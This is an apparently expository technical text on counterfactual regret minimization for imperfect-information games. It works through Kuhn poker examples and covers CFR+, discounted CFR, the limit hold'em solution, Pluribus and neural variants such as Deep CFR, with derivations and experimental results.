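$$r^t(I,a)=v_i^{\sigma^t}(I,a)-v_i^{\sigma^t}(I),\qquad R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^t(I,a).$$

In round $T+1$, the player applies regret matching to the totals at $I$, choosing uniformly if none is positive. A program can compute all the values and regrets in a single pass through the tree (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021), multiplying probabilities on the way down and adding up payoffs on the way back.

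### Two rounds with a Queen

In Kuhn poker, suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability 1/2, and player 1 holds the Queen. The opponent then holds the Jack or the King, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. Betting earns an average of 1.5 chips against the Jack and loses 0.5 against the King, so its counterfactual value is $(1.5-0.5)/6=1/6$. Checking earns 0.75 against the Jack and loses 1.25 against the King, for a value of −1/12. The two values average 1/24, so betting has a regret of 1/8 and checking has −1/8.

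The same pass updates player 1's second decision with the Queen, which comes up when player 1 checks and player 2 bets. Player 2 bets with probability 1/2, which reduces the weight of each deal to 1/12. Calling wins two chips from the Jack and loses two to the King, for a value of 0, while folding has a value of −1/6.

| Decision with the Queen | Round 1: probability, value, regret | Round 2: probability, value, regret | Total | Round 3 probability |
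|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move: bet | 1/2, 1/6, 1/8 | 1, −1/6, 0 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| First move: check | 1/2, −1/12, −1/8 | 0, 0, 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| Facing a bet: call | 1/2, 0, 1/12 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Facing a bet: fold | 1/2, −1/6, −1/12 | 0, −1/3, −1/3 | −5/12 | 0 |

By round 2, player 2 has also updated, and now folds only the Jack to a bet and always bets after a check. Betting the Queen therefore wins one chip from the Jack and loses two to the King. Player 1 regrets not checking, and in round 3 checks a quarter of the time.

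In round 2, player 1 always bets the Queen and so never faces the second decision. The regrets at that decision still change, because the counterfactual value ignores the player's own earlier choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason for weighting by the opponent's reach probability instead of both players' joint reach probability.

### Why the local regrets bound the regret of the whole game

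Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the largest positive regrets at that player's information sets. The proof compares the strategy in round $t$ with a fixed alternative $\sigma'$. Suppose the player switches to $\sigma'$ one decision at a time, starting at the top of the tree. Each switch gains the local regret of the new choice, multiplied by the probability that $\sigma'$ itself steers play to that point. The values in between cancel, which leaves

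$$u_i(\sigma',\sigma_{-i}^t)-u_i(\sigma^t)=\sum_I\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)\sum_a\sigma'(I,a)\,r^t(I,a).$$

Because $\sigma'$ is the same in every round, adding up the rounds only replaces each $r^t$ with its running total. The player's total regret is then

$$\max_{\sigma'}\sum_I\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)\sum_a\sigma'(I,a)\,R^T(I,a)\;\le\;\sum_I\max_a\max\bigl(R^T(I,a),0\bigr),$$

since no reach probability exceeds 1. This also explains the weighting. The opponent's reach changes from round to round, so it has to be inside the running total, whereas the player's own reach under $\sigma'$ is constant and can stay outside.

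The first round of Kuhn poker shows how loose the bound can be. Player 1's largest regrets are 1/8 at each of the three first decisions and 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 at the second decisions with the Jack, Queen and King. They add up to a bound of 19/24, or about 0.79. The actual regret is 3/8, because the best response earns 1/2 and the coin-tossing strategy earns 1/8. Betting every card gains the three regrets of 1/8 and never leads to a second decision, but the bound includes the regrets from the second decisions anyway.

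The proof depends on perfect recall. If a player forgot earlier choices, the histories in one information set could have different reach probabilities under $\sigma'$, and a single factor could not represent them all. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) gives a game with imperfect recall in which CFR has high regret.

Regret matching keeps each local total below $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any decision. With $|\mathcal I_i|$ information sets, player $i$'s average regret is therefore at most

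$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T},$$

and by the theorem that links regret to equilibrium, the summed exploitability of the average strategies is at most the sum of this bound over both players. In Kuhn poker that is about $68/\sqrt T$ chips, so the theorem needs 46 million rounds to guarantee 0.01. For poker, Zinkevich and colleagues found a tighter bound that does not grow as the program distinguishes more hands.

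### Two tables with opposite weights

The output of CFR is the average strategy

$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)},$$

which is the reach-weighted average from extensive-form fictitious play. It uses the player's own reach, while the regrets use the reach of chance and the opponent. In the example, player 1 reaches the second decision with the Queen with probability 1/2 in round 1, 0 in round 2 and 1/4 in round 3, and calls there with probabilities 1/2, 1 and 1. The average strategy calls with probability $(1/4+0+1/4)/(3/4)=2/3$. An unweighted average would give 5/6, because it counts round 2 in full.

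The two weights are easy to confuse in code. The pseudocode in Tammelin's (2014) *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* weights each addition to the average strategy by a factor written $\pi_{-i}$. Despite its subscript, this is the correct weight, because the pass that updates player $i$ adds to the average at the other player's decisions, where $\pi_{-i}$ is that player's own reach.

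A program therefore stores two numbers for each action at each information set, a cumulative regret and a running sum for computing the average strategy. Training never reads the running sums, but they take up as much memory as the regrets. For limit hold'em, storing both would take 262 terabytes at four bytes per number, even after merging equivalent hands.

### Sampling the tree

Limit hold'em was too large for Zinkevich and colleagues to store in full, so they sorted hands into ten groups of similar strength in each betting round. This left a smaller game, called an abstraction, with 1.65 × 10¹² states and 57 million information sets. A full pass through it was still too slow, so each iteration dealt one random combination of groups and updated only the 6,378 information sets consistent with it. After 200 million iterations, each state had been visited fewer than 2.5 times on average,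 but the average strategy's exploitability within the abstraction was below 13 thousandths of a bet per hand. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, it was 2.2 thousandths.

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), by Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, generalises this idea. In its most widely used form, external sampling, the program picks one player to update and explores all of that player's actions, but samples a single action for the opponent and for chance at each of their moves. It then reaches an information set with probability $\pi_{-i}$, the weight used in the counterfactual value, so it can add the payoff differences unweighted. In the first round of the Kuhn example, player 1 has the Queen in a third of the deals, and the regret for betting in those deals averages 3/8 of a chip. Averaged over all deals, that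 is 1/8, the same as in the full calculation. Each sampled update is noisy but correct on average, and the total regret stays bounded with high probability.

### CFR+ and the weighted average

Unlike the original, Tammelin's CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero (regret matching+), updates the players in turn instead of simultaneously, passes through the whole tree without sampling, and weights round $t$ by $t$ in the average strategy.

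Resetting helps when the best action changes. In the earlier regret-matching run of matching pennies, player 1's total for Heads had fallen to −5 when Heads became the better choice in round 7, and player 1 did not play it until round 11. If the total had been zero, player 1 would have started playing Heads in round 8. In the Kuhn example, resetting would make the total for checking the Queen 1/6 after round 2 instead of 1/24, so player 1 would check with probability 4/7 in round 3 instead of 1/4.

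Resetting also makes the increasing weights safe. Let $Q^t$ be an action's total under regret matching+. Its changes are at least as large as the true regrets, so the weighted regret is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,(Q^t-Q^{t-1})=T\,Q^T-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}Q^t\;\le\;T\,Q^T,$$

where the inequality holds because no $Q^t$ is negative. With plain regret matching, the totals can be far below zero and the argument breaks down. Suppose an action does one point worse than the player's strategy for 100 rounds and then one point better for 100 rounds. Its total regret is zero, but its linearly weighted regret is 10,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 20,100, gives an average regret of about half a point per round.

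Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, used this argument to prove that CFR+'s weighted average converges at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate as CFR, with a constant twice as large. In practice, CFR+ is much faster. On ten random payoff tables with 1,000 actions per player, CFR needed 510 iterations to reduce the players' average loss to a best response to 0.001, and CFR+ needed 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, while CFR did not reach it within 10,000. Linear weights made plain CFR worse.

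### Discounting early rounds

CFR+ gives early strategies less weight in the average, but they still affect the regrets. Brown and Sandholm (2018) illustrate this in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* with a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round the player picks each action with probability 1/3 and loses about 333,333 on average. The first two actions then have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, so the player chooses between them almost evenly, and the gap widens by only about one point per round. Both CFR and CFR+ take 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action.

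Linear CFR weights round $t$ by $t$ in both the regrets and the average. A program can do this by multiplying both tables by $t/(t+1)$ after each round. Linear CFR needs 970 iterations in the same example, and its worst-case bound is only about 15% higher than CFR's.

The early mistake also stays in the average. After 1,000 rounds, a uniform average gives the first strategy a weight of 1/1,000, so the average strategy picks the third action with probability 1/3,000 and loses about 333 points per game from this alone. With linear weights, the first strategy has a weight of about 1/500,000, and the loss is 0.67 points per game.

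In round $t$, discounted CFR multiplies positive regret totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$, negative totals by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$, and the running sums for the average strategy by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$. Linear CFR is the case where all three parameters are 1. Brown and Sandholm recommend $\alpha=3/2$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=2$, which halves negative totals every round and gives round $t$ a weight of about $t^2$ in the average.

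They tested the variants on five games. Four were late stages of no-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, taken from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017. The fifth was a small version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best in the two hold'em games with small pots, where a bad bet can lose forty times the money in the pot, but CFR+ overtook it in long runs. With the recommended settings, Discounted CFR was usually two or three times as fast as CFR+ and never worse. Discounted CFR and CFR+ were about equal in Goofspiel, where a mistake probably never loses very much. Linear CFR with CFR+'s reset added did worse than either Linear CFR or CFR+ alone.

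Brown and Sandholm note that the changes in CFR+ do not improve sampled CFR, but that linear discounting does.

Their bound for CFR+ also shows how far discounting can go. For any weights $w_t$ that never decrease, the weighted average forms an equilibrium to within

$$\frac{w_T}{\sum_t w_t}\,\Delta\,|\mathcal I|\sqrt{|A|}\,\sqrt T,$$

where $|\mathcal I|$ counts both players' information sets. With linear weights, the fraction is about $2/T$ and the bound shrinks. If almost all the weight is on the last round, the fraction is close to 1 and the bound grows with $\sqrt T$. The theory therefore supports favouring recent strategies but gives no guarantee for the current strategy alone.

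### Solving limit hold'em with the current strategy

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues used the current strategy anyway. They ran CFR+ on the full game, which has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets once equivalent hands are merged. The game was about a thousand times larger than any hidden-information game previously solved.

The program rounded the regrets and the average strategy to integers and compressed them, which reduced the regrets to less than 11 terabytes and the average strategy to 6. It split the game into 110,565 parts and distributed them over 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration took 61 minutes. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, the exploitability of the current strategy was 0.986 mbb/g.

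Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution is a strategy that earns at least the game's value from the starting position. They allowed an error too small to detect in a lifetime of play. Someone using the best possible counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would play about 61 million hands. Chance could still shift the average result by about 1 mbb/g, so they set the allowed error at that level.

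The final strategies prove that the dealer's expected profit is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, because the dealer's strategy guarantees at least the lower figure and the opponent's strategy limits the profit to the higher one. The difference, about 2 mbb/g, is the summed exploitability, and the reported exploitability is half of that.

Bowling and colleagues had observed that the exploitability of CFR+'s current strategy regularly approaches zero, so a program could skip computing the average strategy and save memory and time. In this run they did compute an average strategy, but it was more exploitable than the current one, and they discarded it.

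Tammelin and colleagues observed the current strategy converging in limit hold'em and in Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller research game, but they proved convergence only for the weighted average. Tammelin had written in 2014 that the current strategy either converges or "almost" converges, and found that it converged slowly in one-card poker with a small deck. Convergence isn't guaranteed, since the current strategy of regret matching+ fails to converge in the three-by-three game of Cai and colleagues.

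The solution doesn't depend on a convergence proof, though, because the team directly measured the final strategy's exploitability, using a fast method for computing best responses in poker. A proof for the average strategy would not have been enough either, because for a game of this size, Tammelin and colleagues' general bound falls below the full range of payoffs only after more than 10²⁷ iterations. Using the final strategy instead of the average would be much riskier in a game too large for exact measurement.

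Earlier programs show why measuring in the full game matters. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compare their program, Cepheus, with University of Alberta programs that used variants of CFR on abstractions.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
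| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

A strategy can be close to equilibrium within its abstraction and still lose heavily to an opponent who sees distinctions the abstraction ignores. The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 program did, but a worst-case opponent could win much more from the 2009 program.

### Pluribus and averaging from snapshots

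Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, handled the second table differently. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains the method. Before any match, the program used CFR with external sampling to compute a complete strategy, called the blueprint, for an abstraction of the game. It applied linear discounting every 10 minutes for the first 400 minutes, then stopped because the benefit no longer justified the extra multiplications.

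After 800 minutes, the program began to keep a running average of its strategy, but only for the first betting round, where there are few information sets. Every 10,000 iterations, it went through randomly dealt hands for each player, sampling that player's actions from the current strategy and trying every action of the opponents. It added one to a counter for each action it sampled. The counts have the right reach weights for the same reason as in Fictitious Self-Play.

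For the later rounds, the program saved a copy of its current strategy to disk every 200 minutes, and Brown and Sandholm averaged these snapshots at the end. This cut memory use by nearly half and reduced the computation in each iteration. The result is a rougher estimate because the snapshots are a sparse sample of the strategies in a full average. Brown and Sandholm say only that they averaged the snapshots, and they give no weights.

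Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that with six players the average has no theoretical advantage over the current strategy, but they used it anyway.

During play, Pluribus improved on the blueprint by running CFR on the part of the game still ahead, then playing the strategy from the last iteration instead of the weighted average. The average keeps small probabilities of poor actions from earlier iterations, some of which the last strategy avoids. Pluribus still used the average to estimate which cards each player was likely to hold. Brown and Sandholm accept that playing the last strategy could make the program more exploitable, but argue that it was too unpredictable to exploit in practice.

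Pluribus won 47.7 mbb per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, with a standard error of 25. That is good evidence that the whole system was strong, but not that either shortcut was harmless. Testing each design choice separately would have taken too many hands, because luck has a large effect on no-limit results.

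## Deep CFR (2019)

Most programs for large poker games ran tabular CFR on an abstraction of the game to keep its two tables small. Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, runs on the full game and replaces both tables with neural networks. A value network for each player replaces the regret table, and a single average-policy network replaces the table of running strategy sums. An earlier method, Regression CFR (2015), predicted regrets with regression trees, but it needed hand-made features and full passes through the game tree, and it was tested only on toy games.

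### One iteration

Deep CFR uses external sampling. When it is player 1's turn to learn in iteration $t$, the program does the following:

1. It makes $K$ partial passes through the game tree (10,000 in the main experiments), trying every action at player 1's decisions and sampling one everywhere else.
2. At every decision, it gets the acting player's strategy by regret matching on the outputs of that player's value network, which has one output per action.
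3. At player 1's decisions, it works out how much better each action did than the current strategy. It stores these sampled regrets in player 1's value memory, with the information set and the number $t$.
4. At player 2's decisions, it stores player 2's probabilities for all actions in the strategy memory, again with the information set and $t$.
5. It discards player 1's value network and trains a new one, from random starting parameters, on everything in the value memory.

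The players then swap roles. The program trains the average-policy network only once, on the strategy memory, after the last iteration.

Each memory holds up to 40 million records and uses reservoir sampling once it is full. In flop hold'em, each retraining takes 4,000 steps of 10,000 records, so the program draws each record in a full memory about once. The network takes the raw cards and the betting history as input. It represents each card as the sum of three learned vectors, for its rank, its suit and the card itself, so what it learns about one queen carries over to the others.

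When no predicted regret is positive, Deep CFR plays the action with the highest predicted value instead of choosing uniformly.

### Why the value network can learn averages

The value network is trained on noisy regrets from single passes, collected over all iterations, rather than on cumulative regrets. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average of these regrets at each information set. This average can replace the cumulative regret because the number of regrets recorded in each iteration gives that iteration the right weight.

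When player $p$ is learning, a pass reaches information set $I$ with probability $\pi_{-p}^t(I)$, the reach of chance and the opponent. Brown and colleagues show that a record made there has an expected value of $r^t(I,a)/\pi_{-p}^t(I)$, where $r^t$ is the counterfactual regret. This ratio is the action's advantage, meaning its expected gain over the current strategy once play has reached $I$. The average over the whole memory is then

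$$\frac{\sum_t \pi_{-p}^t(I)\cdot r^t(I,a)/\pi_{-p}^t(I)}{\sum_t \pi_{-p}^t(I)}=\frac{R^T(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_{-p}^t(I)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action at $I$, so it cancels in regret matching. The network's targets also stay within the range of the payoffs, whereas cumulative regrets can grow throughout the run.

### Strategy samples from the opponent's turn

The average strategy has to weight each past strategy by the player's own reach probability. Player 1's traversals can't provide this weighting because they try all of player 1's actions, so how often they visit an information set doesn't depend on player 1's strategy.

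During player 2's passes, player 1 samples one action from its current strategy at each decision, while player 2 tries every action. The expected number of visits to player 1's information set $I$ is therefore player 1's own reach multiplied by the probability of the chance moves that lead there. The chance factor is the same in every iteration, so the record counts weight each iteration's strategy correctly, as they do in Fictitious Self-Play.

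Deep CFR also avoids the bias that changing opponents cause in Fictitious Self-Play. The exploring opponent tries every action in every iteration, so its contribution to the counts never changes.

Suppose a player's strategy at some information set is (1, 0) in iteration 1, when its own reach is 0.2, and (0, 1) in iteration 2, when its own reach is 0.6. With 1,000 passes per iteration, and ignoring chance, the memory receives about 200 records of (1, 0) and 600 of (0, 1). Deep CFR multiplies the squared error of each record by its iteration number. If the network gives the first action probability $p$, the total error is

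$$1\cdot200\cdot2(1-p)^2+2\cdot600\cdot2p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p=200/1400=1/7$. The target strategy is (1/7, 6/7). Other weights would give different answers. The last row of the table assumes that the opponent's reach is 0.9 in iteration 1 and 0.1 in iteration 2.

| Weight on each strategy | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reach × $t$, as in Deep CFR | 0.2 | 1.2 | (1/7, 6/7) |
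| Own reach only | 0.2 | 0.6 | (1/4, 3/4) |
| $t$ only | 1 | 2 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Opponent's reach × $t$, from samples taken on the player's own turn | 0.9 | 0.2 | (9/11, 2/11) |

The factor $t$ comes from Linear CFR. It applies to the regrets as well as the strategies, because the link between low regret and equilibrium holds only if both use the same iteration weights. The reservoir remains a uniform sample of all iterations, and the weights enter only in the loss. Brown and colleagues rescale them by $2/T$, which keeps the average weight near 1 as the run gets longer.

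*Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the sampling argument for programs that follow only one line of play per pass. In this scheme, the learning player acts uniformly at random and the other player uses its current strategy. As the number of samples per iteration grows, the strategy with the smallest squared error approaches the own-reach-weighted average. The proof assumes independent records, but the program stores every decision along each line of play, and these are not independent.

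### Squared error against classification

Neural Fictitious Self-Play stores the action a player took and trains a classifier on it, whereas Deep CFR stores the whole list of probabilities. For records $\sigma_k$ at one information set, with weights $w_k$ and weighted mean $\bar\sigma$, the squared error of a prediction $\Pi$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_k w_k\lVert\sigma_k-\Pi\rVert^2=\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\Bigr)\lVert\Pi-\bar\sigma\rVert^2+\sum_k w_k\lVert\sigma_k-\bar\sigma\rVert^2 .$$

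The network cannot affect the second part, so the best prediction is the mean. A classifier trained on actions sampled from the same strategies has the same optimum on average, because the expected frequency of each action is its mean probability. (Unlike the averaged actions in *RoboStriker*, the average of several mixed strategies is itself a usable mixed strategy.)

Stored actions are noisier training data than stored probabilities. Suppose half of a player's past strategies call with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.4. A stored probability has a variance of 0.01 around the mean of 0.3. A stored action, recorded as 1 for a call and 0 for a fold, has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so estimating the average as precisely as one stored probability does takes 21 stored actions. Neural Fictitious Self-Play would gain little from storing probabilities, since its best responses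 hardly randomise, but regret matching often produces mixed strategies.

Brown and colleagues note that any Bregman divergence would also work as the loss, since the mean minimises all of them. Cross-entropy on the whole probability distribution has the same minimiser. The choice matters only when the network can't fit the data exactly. Squared error penalises a prediction of 0.04 for an action that should have probability 0 as much as a prediction of 0.54 for one that should have 0.50. With two actions, cross-entropy penalises the first mistake about thirteen times as heavily as the second. Training with it would therefore do more to reduce small probabilities of terrible actions.

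### Results in hold'em

In flop hold'em, Deep CFR reached a summed exploitability of 37 mbb/g, compared with 47 for Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) with the same network design and the best settings from a search. The NFSP implementation was a strong baseline because in Leduc poker it reached a halved exploitability of 37 mbb/g, substantially lower than Heinrich and Silver had reported.

Deep CFR also needed fewer samples than NFSP, but its advantage in running time was smaller because both methods spend most of their time training networks. Its final performance was about the same as that of a tabular method that sorted situations into 3.6 million groups, and it reached that level much faster. It also needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than tabular CFR on the full game with only equivalent hands merged. These sample counts somewhat overstate Deep CFR's advantage, since a table lookup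 takes far less computation than a network evaluation.

Limit hold'em was too large for Brown and colleagues to measure exploitability, so they tested Deep CFR in matches against Neural Fictitious Self-Play and against CFR solutions of three abstractions. All results have a margin of error of ±2 mbb/g.

| Opponent | Deep CFR (mbb/g) | Neural Fictitious Self-Play (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Fictitious Self-Play | +43 | – |
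| Abstraction with 3.3 million groups | +6 | −40 |
| Abstraction with 33 million groups | −6 | −49 |
| Abstraction with 330 million groups | −11 | −55 |

For comparison, Polaris, a program whose largest abstractions had about 300 million groups, beat human professionals by about 52 mbb/g in 2007. Losing by 11 mbb/g to an abstraction of that size is a good result for a program without poker-specific features. But it is weak evidence of how the program would do against a worst-case opponent, as the matches between Cepheus and older programs showed.

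### What the ablations found

Brown and colleagues then changed one component of Deep CFR at a time in flop hold'em. Five runs of the standard version gave consistent results, with a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/g after 450 iterations.

With sliding-window memories, exploitability began to rise once the memories were full, even when they could hold samples from many iterations. With reservoir sampling, exploitability kept falling. A window on the value memory discards old regret samples, and a window on the strategy memory drops old strategies from the average. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

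When Deep CFR kept training the same value network instead of starting from scratch each time, its final exploitability was about 50% higher. Brown and colleagues suspect that a network trained on a changing target gets stuck in poor solutions. Choosing actions uniformly when no predicted regret was positive also raised final exploitability by 50%. Small errors can make every predicted regret negative at an information set where one action is clearly best, and uniform play then gives the bad actions the same probability as the best one. Without linear weighting, learning was slower but reached a similar final exploitability.

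Fewer passes per iteration also slowed learning but did not change the final exploitability. Fewer training steps per iteration raised the final exploitability without changing the speed of learning. One would expect this if sampling noise averages out over iterations and errors in the network's fit do not.

Deep CFR trains each value network from scratch on a fixed data set, so the learner need not be a neural network. In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. With identical training budgets, the trees did better than neural networks inside Deep CFR on all five hidden-information games tested, including Leduc poker and a two-round hold'em game that reveals all five public cards at once. The researchers think this is because the noisy, shifting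 regret targets favour trees.

### What Theorem 1 covers

Brown and colleagues prove a regret bound that allows for errors in the value networks. Let $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ be a limit on how far a value network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible value. With probability at least $1-\rho$, player $p$'s average regret after $T$ iterations is at most

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\Bigr)\frac{\Delta|\mathcal I_p|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}+4|\mathcal I_p|\sqrt{|A|\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}} .$$

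The first term is the usual bound for external sampling and shrinks as the run gets longer. The second term does not shrink, so a persistent fitting error can leave the players with persistent regret.

The last steps of the proof mistakenly use a squared error where the preceding inequality has an unsquared one. The mistake is visible in the units, because regret is measured in chips and $\sqrt{\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ is not. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality repairs the argument if the root-mean-square error $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ replaces $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ in the formula. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because the fourth root of a small error is much larger than its square root.

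Either way, the bound is too loose to use for prediction. In Kuhn poker, with six information sets per player and payoffs from −2 to 2, keeping the second term below 0.01 chips would require a root-mean-square error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ chips. The proof also assumes that the value memories never fill up and leaves out linear weighting, but the experiments use linear weighting and memories that do fill up.

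### Errors that stay out of training

Theorem 1 bounds the regret of the strategies that the value networks produce. Low regret implies that the exact average of these strategies is close to equilibrium. But Deep CFR plays the average-policy network's approximation of that average, and the theorem does not bound the approximation error.

Unlike in Neural Fictitious Self-Play, however, the imitation cannot disturb training, because Deep CFR trains the average-policy network only after the last iteration. Both players' moves come from the value networks, and no regret depends on the average strategy. If the final network is unsatisfactory, a researcher can train a larger one on the same strategy memory without repeating self-play.

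It is also possible to bound the damage. Take the exact average strategy and replace it with the network's output one decision at a time, starting at the top of the tree. Let $d(I)$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two strategies' probabilities at $I$. Against any opponent, the replacement at $I$ costs at most $\Delta\,d(I)$ times the probability that play reaches $I$. That probability is at most the player's own reach times the chance factor, which is exactly the rate at which $I$ appears in the strategy memory. The total cost is therefore at most

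$$\Delta\cdot W\cdot(\text{average of } d \text{ over the player's records}),$$

where $W$ is the average number of records that one pass leaves for the player, and both averages use the weights $t$. In Kuhn poker $W$ is at most 2, so an average discrepancy of 0.001 costs at most 0.008 chips. The bound contains no factor for the number of information sets, and it holds for an opponent who steers anywhere in the tree, because the exploring player went everywhere when the program collected the samples.

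The bound doesn't account for sampling noise in the memory, and it can't be used to predict how small the discrepancy will be when 40 million records cover more than a billion information sets. Steinberger measured the effect in 2019.

Errors in the value networks affect later play because they change the next strategy and therefore the next samples. But the program measures regret against the strategy it actually played, including its mistakes, so the regrets stored in memory reflect those mistakes and the next network can correct them. Retraining from the raw samples also keeps one network's error out of the next network's target.

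### Double Neural CFR

Li, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, developed a similar method at the same time, but treated the networks more like tables. A table adds each iteration's regret to the old total. Their regret network does the same by learning to output its own previous prediction plus the newly sampled regret. A second network does this for the running sum behind the average strategy, and its target is

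$$\mathcal S^{t}(I,a)+\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a),$$

where $\mathcal S^t$ is the network's previous output. The player's own reach appears explicitly as a factor here, whereas Deep CFR gets it from the number of records. The program therefore removes duplicate records before training. Each network starts from its previous parameters, because an iteration visits only some information sets and the network has to remember the rest. Li and colleagues also divide the cumulative regret by $\sqrt t$ to keep it in a stable range.

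The second network's errors cannot change the regrets, because play does not depend on that network. But the errors can accumulate in the average, because each round of training treats the previous round's output as correct. Deep CFR's average-policy network avoids this accumulation because it is trained only once, on the original probabilities.

In no-limit Leduc poker, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06 in 200 iterations and 0.02 in 1,000, about the same as with tables. Li and colleagues cite a million iterations for Neural Fictitious Self-Play to reach 0.06, but the methods do very different amounts of work per iteration, so the iteration counts are not a useful comparison. Replacing only one of the two tables with a network worked slightly better than replacing both. In a larger variant with 3.7 million information sets, the method still converged although each iteration visited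 only 0.53% of them.

Brown and colleagues wrote that the approach "may not be theoretically sound" but did not explain why. One weakness may be that an information set's running sum does not grow in iterations that don't sample it, so the sum depends on how often the set is sampled as well as on the player's reach.

### Discounted and predictive versions (2025)

Deep CFR can imitate Linear CFR because Linear CFR's weights apply to each stored record separately. Faster tabular methods such as CFR+ reset regret totals along the way, so each total depends on its whole history and cannot be recovered by averaging stored raw regrets. To get around this, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (November 2025) returned to networks that carry totals forward from one iteration to the next.

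The new algorithms are model-free, which here means that they learn from complete games and never go back to try a second action. Each iteration plays 10,000 games, clears the value memory and fits the next value network to the target

$$\max\bigl(R^{t-1}(I,a),0\bigr)\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha+1}+\bar r(I,a),$$

where $R^{t-1}$ is the previous network's output and $\bar r$ is a newly sampled advantage. The maximum performs the reset from CFR+, and the fraction is the discount from discounted CFR. This version has the name VR-DeepDCFR+. The predictive version, VR-DeepPDCFR+, trains another network on the latest advantages alone. It assumes that the next iteration's advantages will look much the same and adds them to the totals before computing the next strategy.

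The "VR" stands for variance reduction. Sampling only one action per decision makes payoffs very noisy, so another network estimates the value of every action from the full history, including both players' hidden cards. The program uses these estimates for the actions it did not take and corrects the estimate for the action it took. Only training uses the hidden cards.

The program still trains the average-policy network once, at the end, by minimizing squared error on a reservoir of lists of action probabilities. The only change is the weight, which is now $(t/T)^2$ instead of $t$.

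The sampling makes this average less exact than Deep CFR's. The learning player acts uniformly at random 60% of the time and otherwise follows its current strategy, so its contribution to the probability of reaching a decision changes between iterations. With two actions, it chooses each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. In the earlier example with weights of $t^2$, the correct average gives the first action a probability of 1/13, or about 0.08. If the learning player leads there with probability 0.7 in iteration 1 and 0.3 in iteration 2, the network learns 0.16 instead. The distortion can grow with each earlier decision by the learning player. Chen and colleagues avoid it by making that player always act uniformly at random.

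*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* describes the result as a weighted form of CFR. The argument for regrets has a similar gap, because the networks sum advantages without weighting them by the opponent's reach probability, and the standard proof requires that weight inside the sum. The theorems show what the networks estimate from the samples, but not that the whole procedure converges.

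The study ran seven algorithms four times each on eight small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and two sizes each of Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. Each run had ten million games of training. In most of the games, the new algorithms reached low exploitability faster than Neural Fictitious Self-Play, two policy-gradient methods, a one-action-per-decision version of Deep CFR, and DREAM, a 2020 descendant of Deep CFR with a similar variance reduction. The comparison slightly favours the new algorithms, because the team tuned $\alpha$ and the averaging exponent for them but took most of the other algorithms' settings from earlier work. Learning slowed when the team removed the advantage-based totals, the discounting with resets, or the variance reduction.

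The value networks in these algorithms continue training from their previous parameters, an approach that raised Deep CFR's exploitability by 50%. The difference may be due to the training targets. When Deep CFR's network continued from its previous parameters, it had to refit a growing memory each time, whereas these networks already output the previous total and only have to learn the latest change. Continuing also takes fewer training steps than restarting, and the running time is about the same as DREAM's.

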